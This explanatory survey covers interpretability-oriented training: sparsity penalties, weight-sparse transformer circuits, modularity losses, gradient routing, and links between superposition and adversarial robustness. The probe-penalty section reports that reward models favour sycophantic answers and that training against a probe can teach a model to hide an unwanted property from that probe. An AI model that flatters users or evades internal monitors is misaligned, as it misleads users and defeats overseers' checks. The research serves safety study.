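L0 gives the cleanest result because it removes the small weight without shrinking the large one. But it is hard to train with, since a small change in a nonzero weight doesn't change the number of nonzero weights, so the penalty's gradient is zero. L1 has a usable gradient, but it shrinks every weight. With L1, ordinary gradient steps also tend to move weights back and forth across zero, so developers need a rule that sets very small weights to zero.

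### How a network can evade the penalty

Applied to activations, an L1 penalty has a loophole in ReLU networks. Take a neuron with input weights w, bias b and output weight v. Halving w and b halves its activation, and doubling v restores its effect on the output:

2v × ReLU(½(w · x + b)) = v × ReLU(w · x + b)

If a neuron's activation is 4 and its output weight v is 3, halving the activation and doubling v leaves the neuron's contribution at 12 but lowers the L1 penalty from 4 to 2. Repeating this change 20 times divides the penalty by about a million, yet the neuron is active on the same texts. A lower L1 penalty is therefore not evidence of sparser activations, so sparsity has to be measured by counting how many activations are zero.

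A limit on the size of the output weights closes the loophole, because v can't double once it has reached the limit. Weight decay only makes the loophole costly. Suppose the average activation, the length of w and the size of v all start at 1, and the bias is negligible. If training divides w by c and multiplies v by c, the two penalties add up to

λ/c + (μ/2)(1/c² + c²)

where μ is the strength of weight decay. The sum is lowest when c⁴ = (λ/μ)c + 1. If λ is 7.5 times μ, that gives c = 2, so training would halve the activation and stop there.

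An L1 penalty on the weights themselves is harder to evade by rescaling. If the absolute values of a neuron's input weights add up to 8 and those of its output weights add up to 2, rescaling can lower the total from 10 to 8, by making both sums 4, but no further. Rescaling can't lower an L0 penalty at all, because it never changes which values are zero.

### Weight decay and superposition

Weight decay can affect interpretability more directly. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to change the degree of superposition in small networks based on those of Elhage and colleagues.

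The triangle of three features in two dimensions helps to explain why this works. If a feature's vector has length r instead of 1, the network recovers r² when that feature is active alone, because it uses the vector once to compress the input and again to recover it. For a feature that is active in a share p of cases, the error and the weight decay together cost about

p(1 − r²)² + ½λr²

This is lowest at r² = 1 − λ/(4p), or at r² = 0 if p is below λ/4. Weight decay can produce an exact zero here because it is proportional to r², the amount recovered, so it acts on that amount like an L1 penalty.

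With λ = 0.1, features that are active 10%, 5% and 2% of the time have r² values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0, respectively. The network is easier to label only because it has lost the rarest feature, which lets it represent each of the other two with its own neuron.

### Training with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI enforced sparsity with a hard constraint instead of a penalty. After every AdamW step, their training code keeps the weights that are largest in magnitude in each matrix and sets the others to zero. If a matrix contained only 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.02, keeping half would leave 0.9 and −0.4. Training still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough.

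The share of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A similar rule keeps the largest quarter of the activations at many points in each layer. Gao and colleagues also tested a smooth approximation to an L0 penalty, which gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. When the penalty was strong, it often set all of a model's weights to zero.

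Most of the models had eight layers and hidden states with 2,048 channels. They were trained only on Python code written by other language models, part of which was deliberately simple and repetitive. These conditions make simple mechanisms easier to find.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

A circuit is the part of a model that carries out a particular task. The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well.

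A node in a circuit can be a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the hidden state. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

Pruning gives each node a switch. If the switch is off, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training text, whatever the input. This is called mean ablation. The model's weights don't change, and training adjusts only the switches to minimise

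task loss + κ × number of nodes kept

The method uses an L0 penalty on nodes. A switch has no useful gradient, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The target is a task loss of 0.15, the same loss as giving the correct token a probability of about 86% every time.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges at any given task loss, averaged over the tasks. They also checked faithfulness, meaning whether a circuit reflects what the full model does. The model could still do the task when they ablated everything outside the circuit, but its performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit.

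Mean ablation is a lenient test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on some other text and check that the circuit still works. In early experiments, the researchers found this stricter test much harder to pass.

### Closing a quotation in nine edges

The model uses a circuit with 12 nodes and nine edges to close a string opened by a bracket and a single quotation mark earlier in the code.

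1. In the first feed-forward step, two neurons respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the last token, a later attention head has a query that is always positive. Its key comes from the neuron that detects either kind of mark, so the head attends mainly to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the other neuron, which is negative in this case.
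4. The negative value raises the score of a single closing mark and lowers that of a double one.

If the product of query and key were 8 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens, the mark would receive e⁸/(e⁸ + 20), or 99.3%, of the attention. The head would then pass on almost all of the negative value.

The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the model. One of the nodes also has a clear meaning on ordinary code outside the task. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they selected this example and that not every node is as clear.

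### A circuit that predicts mistakes

In another task, the model must close a list with either one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to suggest a nested list.

The model uses an average to count open brackets, which is unreliable because two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20. It should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested this on the full, unpruned model, which made the predicted mistake, as did similarly capable dense models. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list also caused the sparse model to close two brackets instead of one.

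People used a description of the mechanism to predict errors they had not seen. This is better evidence of understanding, in Sharkey and colleagues' sense, than the small size of the circuit.

The larger circuits were harder to follow. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and parts the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. For a third task, tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string, they could describe a plausible two-step algorithm but could not cleanly separate the circuit into parts. Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's work, and the researchers had chosen those three because the circuits looked simple.

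### What sparse training costs

At a fixed total number of parameters, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but prediction worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. A wider model can spread the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. But Gao and colleagues could not yet keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but usually enlarged the circuits.

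Weight-sparse models need extra compute partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues expect that weight-sparse models will probably never match the most capable dense ones.

They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two models' hidden states. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-type channel from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A second edit, meant to make the model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. The method may offer a way to explain ordinary models, but the published evidence consists of these two examples.

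### Can pruning invent a circuit?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. On two tasks involving pronouns, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense model. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models did better than the dense one, and by a smaller margin.

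Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. After a phrase containing a man's name, the correct next word was "is", and after a woman's name it was "when". No model had learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Pruning searches for any combination of deletions that gives a low task loss, so it can assemble a mechanism that the full model doesn't use.

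Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In another test, Drori pruned on sentences with two names of opposite genders, where the pronoun should match the first name. A circuit can also get these sentences right by always choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name's gender, but this fails when both names have the same gender. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found circuits that gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero in that case, whereas the full model gave it 81% on average.

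Drori mostly set deleted activations to zero instead of their average because this made the circuits smaller, but concedes that averages might have been more faithful. The results are therefore evidence against trusting a small circuit with a low loss, but they don't show that sparse training fails. This objection applies less to the bracket circuit because the errors predicted from it appeared in the full model.

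### Reading one weight at a time

Another test doesn't require choosing a task in advance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and looked for the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. They asked another language model to write a short program that identifies such places, for example "the current word is *import* or *from*". Then they checked the program by restoring the weight only at the places the program identified.

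Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only at the positions the program picks out leaves a rise of 0.0001, so the program recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only at the other positions leaves a rise of 0.0008, which recovers 20%. The program's score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its program scores at least 0.75 and picks out no more than half of all positions.

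| Model | Passes on the text used to write the program | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from OpenAI | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. Testing on new text changes the results most for the dense models, where nearly all the apparent successes disappear. The rates vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the programs, but the order of the four models stays the same.

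The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so the dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights. For every 100 nonzero weights in the sparse model, about 10 are interpretable and 90 are not. The corresponding 5,000 or so in the dense model include about 75 that are interpretable and 4,925 that are not. Sparse training therefore leaves far fewer uninterpretable weights, but also fewer interpretable ones.

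Part of the difference may arise because a single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect, which is harder to measure reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that their programs describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### FactorEngram adds an L1 term to a memory

An L1 penalty can also improve a model without anyone checking what it did to the model's internals. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FactorEngram*, added a memory for short phrases to a transformer. At each position, it looks up the latest token, the latest two and the latest three in tables. The tables return coefficients z_j, which set how much of each vector d_j in a shared dictionary to use:

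e = Σ_j α_j z_j d_j

The gates α_j lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current hidden state. For the phrase "the bank", they might give more weight to some dictionary vectors in a text about money and to others in a text about a river. The training loss includes λ times the sum of the absolute values of z, averaged over positions and memory layers.

The penalty helped at moderate strength. The table shows results for a transformer with 340 million parameters, not counting the memory. The last column shows results on the hardest of three tests of finding a fact in a long text.

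| λ | Perplexity on WikiText | Average benchmark accuracy | Hardest retrieval test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 23.19 | 48.10 | 22.1 |
| 0 | 21.47 | 49.49 | 31.8 |
| 0.0001 | 21.18 | 49.43 | 43.2 |
| 0.001 | 21.29 | 49.82 | 58.3 |
| 0.01 | 23.89 | 47.77 | 17.8 |

Yang and colleagues describe the dictionary vectors as semantic components and cite work on sparse autoencoders as an inspiration. But they report only perplexity, accuracy and retrieval, so they at most imply that the vectors are interpretable. They don't count how many coefficients are zero, list the phrases that share a dictionary vector, or switch a vector off to see what changes.

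The rescaling loophole applies here too. The memory passes e through a matrix V before adding it to the hidden state. Because the gates don't depend on the coefficients, halving every coefficient in the tables and doubling V halves the penalty without changing the output. The training settings include weight decay, which should discourage this. But without a count of zeros, we can't conclude from the better scores that the memory became sparse.

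The design is also harder to interpret because unrelated phrases must share some coefficients. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion pairs, but the table for pairs has only 250,000 slots. A dictionary vector that appears for two unrelated phrases may not represent anything they have in common.

### Are ordinary models already sparse?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether special training or a sparse autoencoder is needed to find small circuits. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, on sentences such as "The parents …", where the next verb should be "are" and not "is". A circuit's faithfulness is

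(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with all the candidate nodes ablated. If m is 5 for M, 4.6 for C and 1 for ∅, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9.

A circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the behaviour. The circuit was about as sparse as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues found that much earlier work had measured the output of the feed-forward step, where the neurons are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap in sparsity with sparse-autoencoder circuits.

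In the Llama study, which started from the 1,000 most influential neurons, a circuit needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. The string-closing circuit has nine edges, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks differ, and an edge in the Llama study is an estimated influence between two neurons, not a single weight. Still, a dense model can use few neurons for a task while connecting them in a very complicated way, and weight sparsity removes those connections.

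A second experiment tested what some of the neurons mean. An automatic method found 257 neurons that influenced the model's answer when it was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

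These interventions show that some neurons in an ordinary model have a recognisable role. They don't explain the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit, and Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Small circuits and readable ones

The results differ in how much they tell a person about the mechanism.

| Result | What the test measured | Evidence of a readable mechanism |
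|---|---|---|
| Sparse models' circuits 16 times smaller | Number of edges | Indirect |
| String-closing circuit | Role of every part, checked by intervention | Strong, for one simple task |
| Bracket circuit | Errors predicted on new inputs | Strong, though the full circuit is larger |
| Single weights in sparse models | When a weight matters, on new text | Partial |
| FactorEngram | Perplexity, accuracy and retrieval | None |
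| 200 neurons for verb agreement in Llama | Number of neurons | Indirect |
| Dallas circuit in Llama | Effect of changing named groups of neurons | Good for selected neurons |

The best evidence that sparse training makes a model easier to read comes from a few short Python tasks. For larger models, the more practical result may be that some neurons are already readable after ordinary training. No comparable test shows that adding a sparsity penalty would make more of them readable.

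## Can training give parts of a network separate, known jobs?

Developers can train a network whose neurons form groups with almost no connections between them, but the groups don't reliably do different things. Weight sparsity reduces the number of connections without controlling which neurons they join. Modularity penalties are meant to control that too, in the hope that people could then study each group separately. Other methods use labelled examples to choose where a network stores a particular concept.

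### Charging for long connections

A fully connected layer has no layout. If two of its neurons swap places and take all their weights with them, the output stays the same, and so do weight decay and the L1 penalty. Nothing in ordinary training encourages neurons that work together to sit together. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, give every neuron a position in space, by analogy with the brain, where long connections cost energy and room. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, minimises

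L = L_prediction + λ Σ d_ij |w_ij|

where w_ij is the weight between neurons i and j, and d_ij is the distance between them. Biases carry a similar charge. If every distance were the same, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty.

In the earlier one-weight example, training on prediction alone gives w = a. The new penalty reduces the weight to a − λd, where d is the connection's length, or to zero if λd is larger than a. Suppose two connections are equally useful, with a = 0.6, and λ = 0.4. The connection of length 0.5 then has a weight of 0.4, while the one of length 2.5 has a weight of zero because its λd is 1.

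Gradient steps alone can leave two cooperating neurons at opposite ends of their layers. So every 200 steps, the training code tests swapping the most heavily connected neurons with others in the same layer, and keeps the swaps that shorten the wiring.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark tested the method on networks small enough to train on a laptop processor within two hours. One network had to calculate two formulas, the first from inputs 2 and 4 and the second from inputs 1 and 3. It split into two halves with no visible connection between them, as one would hope when two tasks share no inputs.

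Another network learned to add numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Its wiring formed three modules, but removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each module probably supplies a part of the answer that the others lack, so studying one alone would not explain how the network adds. Liu, Gan and Tegmark liken this to majority voting, but a majority vote among three correct voters would survive the loss of one.

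In another experiment, a two-layer transformer was trained to infer the slope of a line from one example and apply it to a new input. Several neurons correlated with the slope, but none determined it alone. Pairs of neurons encoded it together in a nonlinear way.

The penalty lowered accuracy only slightly on handwritten digits (98.0%, against 98.5% without it), but on one of the formulas it raised the error about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013. The layout also depended on chance, since adding noise of about one millionth to the addition network's initial weights made its later layers come out quite differently. The method can therefore make modules visible after training, but it doesn't let a developer say beforehand which neurons will do what.

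Much of this evidence consists of diagrams where a person can see the modules. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the length penalty to reinforcement learning and adds methods for extracting modules and describing what they do.

### Charging for weights between groups

A clusterability loss needs no positions. The developer divides a layer's input neurons and output neurons into k groups, pairs them up, and measures how much of the weight lies within the pairs. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, define

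C = (Σ W_ij² over i and j in the same group) / (Σ W_ij² over all i and j)

and train the network to minimise L_prediction − λC. In a layer with two inputs, two outputs and two groups, suppose the weights within the groups are 3 and 3 and those between them are 1 and 1. Then C is 18/20, or 0.9.

Squaring the weights stops positive and negative ones from cancelling. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) gives an earlier version of the formula without the squares. If one of the two weights between groups were −1 instead of 1, they would cancel and that version would give 6/6, a perfect score, even though the layer still has both connections.

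C is a ratio, so shrinking the whole matrix doesn't change it. But a network could raise C without changing the connections between groups, by enlarging a within-group weight that carries no signal, such as one from a neuron that is never active. Adding one such weight of 30 to the four in the example would raise C from 0.9 to 0.998. Researchers therefore need to test what the groups do as well as measure C.

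Ordinary training produces little separation by this measure. Golechha and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to look for two groups in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The resulting groups had a C of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) found that trained networks are often more clusterable than randomly initialised ones. The two findings are compatible if that difference is small.

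The loss easily produces separation. The 2024 experiments used a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and a photo classifier with one convolutional layer, which scans the image for local patterns, followed by two layers of 64 neurons. C reached 0.99 with four groups, and the networks performed about as well as before. In the 2025 experiments, λ was 40, which makes the penalty almost a hard constraint. Moving from random groups (C = 0.25) to complete separation lowers the total loss by 30, while a ten-class classifier that only guesses has a prediction loss of 2.3.

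Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia text, and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on chemistry questions. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they applied the loss to the matrices that lead into and out of the feed-forward neurons.

### Did separate wiring produce separate functions?

Researchers can test a group by ablation, as they test a circuit. A group is sufficient if the network still gives the right answer with all the other groups set to zero, and necessary if the network fails when only that group is set to zero.

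In the photo classifier, one group was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. The 2024 paper concluded that the groups had specialised in different classes. The 2025 paper added a missing comparison by dividing an ordinary network into four groups and testing them in the same way. Those groups also specialised in particular classes, so the loss had separated the connections without making the groups more specialised.

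In Gemma, the groups hardly specialised in types of chemistry question, with or without the loss, and the model trained without it performed better. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single group usually couldn't make the correct prediction alone, again with or without the loss. *Modular Training of Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the paper, had reported that one or two groups were enough for most examples in a modular model, while an ordinary model needed three or four for a large share of them. Golechha withdrew the 2024 paper in July 2025, perhaps only because the longer work had replaced it.

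The language-model test is harsh because setting three quarters of a layer to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any in training, so even a specialised group might fail. But the structure also gives reason to expect little specialisation. The loss applies to each weight matrix separately, and the groups in one matrix need not line up with those in the next. In a transformer, the results also return to a hidden state that every later layer can read. Information can therefore mix again as soon as it leaves the separated matrix. Golechha and colleagues note that modules several layers deep would require matching groups from one matrix to the next.

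Even neurons that form clear groups may not have clear jobs. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared methods that group neurons by the information they receive with methods that group them by their effect on the output, and found that the two rarely agreed. They also found that dropout greatly increased modularity, while weight penalties had smaller effects.

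Circuits became smaller, which is a positive result for interpretability. On CIFAR-10, the circuit for a class had on average 61% more weights in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. On handwritten digits, the differences plotted in the 2024 paper average about 38%. Some reduction is almost automatic, because with four equal groups, three quarters of a layer's weights lie between groups and the loss removes nearly all of them. The smaller circuits may therefore be due to sparsity instead of modularity. A fairer comparison would use a network that had lost the same share of its weights at random.

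The CIFAR-10 network was also more than 95% accurate on every class, far above what a network with one convolutional layer normally achieves on new photographs. The tests may therefore have used training images, in which case the circuits could partly reflect memorised examples.

Golechha and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that modular layers should be easier to search for features. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with its size, roughly as e^(cn) for n neurons, where c depends on how much overlap is acceptable. Splitting the layer into four equal, separate groups reduces the total to about 4e^(cn/4). If the undivided layer had room for a million directions, the four groups together would have room for about 126. The calculation assumes that every feature stays inside one group, which the experiments on language models did not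 show.

### Decorrelated activations and single-concept neurons

Instead of cutting connections, a penalty can discourage activations from resembling one another. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, added such a penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, with both probabilities measured against a reference model. The full loss is

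L = L_DPO + 0.0001 × ‖ZZᵀ − I‖²

where each row of Z is a normalised vector of feed-forward activations and I is the identity matrix. Each entry of ZZᵀ is then a cosine similarity, and the penalty is zero when all the vectors are at right angles. It closely resembles the dispersion penalties, but Yan and colleagues wanted neurons that each respond to one concept.

The penalty doesn't measure whether each neuron responds to only one concept. Suppose two concepts produce the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one of them. Rotating both vectors by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). They are still at right angles, so the penalty is still zero, but both neurons now respond to both concepts. The penalty also doesn't rule out superposition, because no three unit vectors in a plane have a lower penalty than the triangle from the toy model.

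Yan and colleagues measured single-concept neurons indirectly. For the Llama models, their main measure was the cosine distance between the activations of different inputs, which is nearly the quantity the penalty acts on. They also measured the variance across activations, which they expected to be large when only a few are active. But doubling every activation also quadruples the variance, without setting any to zero. They also listed the vocabulary items most closely linked to the leading dimension in several layers. In the last layer of a model trained on toxic prompts, the list included "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked". The lists came only from the model with the penalty, so they don't show that DPO alone would have produced less coherent ones.

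The penalty improved the answers, according to GPT-3.5, which judged whether each one met the stated criteria. The cells give the percentage of acceptable answers with DPO alone, with an L1 penalty added, and with decorrelation added.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Reframing negative thoughts | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.0 / 50.0 / 56.0 | 45.6 / 47.8 / 53.3 | 11.1 / 13.3 / 22.2 |
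| Llama 2 7B chat | 30.0 / 28.0 / 43.0 | 69.5 / 62.8 / 75.8 | 68.0 / 67.0 / 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 56.0 / 58.0 / 57.0 | 78.3 / 83.6 / 84.2 | 13.3 / 11.1 / 17.8 |

Decorrelation beat DPO in all nine cases and the L1 penalty in eight. The gains for Llama 3 are the least certain. Its sycophancy scores are all multiples of 1/45, so if the test had 45 questions, the rise from 13.3% to 17.8% is a difference of two answers. Results also depended heavily on which layer received the penalty, and the best layer varied between datasets. Unless the researchers chose the layer using separate data, the penalised models had extra chances to score well.

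These are results about preference training, not about whether people can tell what individual neurons respond to.

### Tying a concept to a chosen direction

Unlike these penalties, selective regularisation targets a specific concept, by pulling labelled examples towards a position that the developer has picked. Developers who use concept ablation have to find a concept's direction in a trained model before they can remove it, but they would already know the direction if they had anchored the concept during training.

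*Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, a research post last edited in May 2026, describes a test with colours. An autoencoder compressed the red, green and blue values of a colour into a vector z of four numbers and then reconstructed the colour from it. The network had only a few hundred parameters. Four penalties shaped z:

- the distance ‖z − a‖ from a fixed point a, for colours labelled "red"
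- the size of the third and fourth coordinates, for colours labelled "vibrant"
- any departure from length 1
- high cosine similarity between different colours.

The labels were deliberately unreliable, to imitate imperfect labelling of internet text. Pure red received its label only half the time, and other reddish colours sometimes received it too. Over many training steps, this noise mostly weakens the pull on red without changing its direction.

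After training, red lay where the penalty had placed it, and the other vivid colours were spaced around a circle in colour-wheel order. The circle follows from the penalties, since a vector of length 1 whose last two coordinates are zero must lie on a circle. Nobody specified the order of the hues, which presumably arose because reconstruction is easier when similar colours are close together. Anchoring red fixes the wheel's rotation but not whether green lies to the left or right of red, so only red has a fully known position.

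The experiment shows that weak labels can place one concept along a chosen direction. It did not test whether removing that direction would make the network lose red and keep blue, which the post lists as a next step. Colour is also an unusually easy case because it has three natural dimensions and redness can be measured exactly. Labelling "deception" in text is far more subjective, and a transformer's representation of a word changes with its context. The post notes these problems and leaves open how much performance a language model might lose.

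### Choosing which weights learn from an example

An anchoring penalty competes with the prediction loss, so a strong one may make the model worse. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adds no penalty and instead controls which parts of the network learn from which data. The whole network processes each example as usual, but the training code multiplies the gradients by a mask as they travel back. In most applications the mask consists of ones, which let a gradient through, and zeros, which block it. The mask can depend on the token, the document or some other label.

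Suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at zero, and the correct output for one topic is 4. Ordinary training gives both weights the same gradient, so each reaches 2, and deleting *a* leaves half the output. If the mask blocks updates to *b* on this topic, *a* reaches 4 and *b* stays at 0, so deleting *a* removes everything the network learned about the topic. A penalty on *b* could also keep it near zero, but would weaken anything useful that *b* had learned from other topics, whereas routing only withholds this topic's updates.

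The method depends on the labels. Suppose half the examples of the topic have no label and update both weights equally. Then *a* receives two updates for every one that *b* receives, and the weights end up at about 2.67 and 1.33, so deleting *a* would leave a third of the output. The mask acts only during training, so other parts of the network can still use whatever the chosen region computes when the network is running.

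In principle, routing is a more direct way to give parts of a network known jobs than a modularity loss, because the developer chooses which part does which job. Golechha and colleagues mention selective removal of an ability as one of routing's stated benefits. Their own method left any specialisation to emerge by itself, and the parts specialised no more than in ordinary training.

### Penalising what a probe reads

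A signal can also come from a model's internals without rearranging them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model, trained on people's preferences, to score a language model's answers. Reward models often favour sycophantic answers. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, use a linear probe to identify markers of sycophancy inside the reward model and penalise them. In outline, the new reward is

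r_new = r − λs

where r is the original reward and s is the strength of the probe's signal. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 5 and a probe signal of 0.9, while an honest one has a reward of 4 and a signal of 0.1. With λ = 2, the new rewards are 3.2 and 3.8, so training now favours the honest answer.

Papadatos and Freedman report that optimising this reward reduced sycophancy in several open models. This suggests that a probe can supply a useful training signal for behaviour, but it is not evidence that the language model became easier to interpret, because the probe reads only the reward model and the method does not control where the language model represents agreement or honesty. More generally, training a model against a probe can teach it to encode the unwanted property in a form the probe no longer detects.

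## Does what makes a model interpretable also make it robust?

In very small networks, storing features in overlapping directions makes them harder to interpret and the network easier to fool, so reducing the overlap can improve both interpretability and robustness. Image classifiers show part of the same pattern, but there is much less evidence for language models. Dispersion losses spread out token representations, but the features inside those representations can still overlap as much as before.

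### Two features that share a direction

Suppose a layer stores feature 1 along v_1 = (1, 0) and feature 2 along v_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Their interference is the dot product of the two directions, which is 0.6. If the features have activations a_1 and a_2, the hidden state is h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2, and reading feature 1 from it gives

v_1 · h = a_1 + 0.6a_2

Someone who sees a reading of 0.6 for feature 1 can't tell whether feature 1 is partly active or feature 2 is fully active. An attacker can exploit the same overlap between the feature directions by adding a little of feature 2 to the input, which raises the reading for feature 1. Likewise, moving the hidden state by 0.1 along v_1 raises the reading for feature 2 by 0.06. If the directions were at right angles, neither feature would affect the other's reading.

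The effect grows with the number of features. If 100 features of length 1 share 20 dimensions, the squares of a feature's overlaps with the other 99 must add up to at least 4 on average, so a typical overlap is about 0.2. On ordinary inputs most features are inactive, and the interference from the active ones partly cancels out. An attacker can change all 100 features slightly, choosing the sign of each change so that the interference adds up. A change of a given length then moves one feature's reading about 2.2 times as much as it could without overlap, since √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.2.

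Overlap also makes vectors harder for people to interpret. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, cite a test by Faruqui and colleagues in which people had to pick out the word that didn't belong in a group. They were right 57% of the time with ordinary word vectors and 71% with sparse versions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call interference between weights a central issue for explaining a model's circuits in general, not just its behaviour on one example.

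### Does superposition cause the weakness?

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with input changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to apply this result to real models because other theories explain adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake) without superposition.

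Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying how often the features were active. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability to attack rose with it. They then used adversarial training, with a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, and superposition fell. In one pair of networks they examined, the average overlap between features was about half as large after adversarial training.

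Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, so the first experiment does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should have weakened the trend, not created it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* by varying both the number of classes and the number of dimensions in a toy classifier. The classifier was right on 11% of attacked inputs with eight classes in two dimensions and on 87% with ten classes in five dimensions, so having more classes can't explain the weakness. When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks changed the prediction without also changing the correct answer.

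Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. An attacker looks for whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and in a large model that may be something other than superposition.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, because nobody can list all the features in a real network. They fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet18 image classifiers, some of them adversarially trained. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the hidden states of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these classifiers had less superposition, and say they can't think of another explanation.

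A network with half as many features in half as many dimensions would be just as crowded, but an autoencoder would have less to reconstruct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also warns that untested confounds limit what this autoencoder-based measure shows about the number of features and their interference. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not test whether reducing it makes a real classifier more robust.

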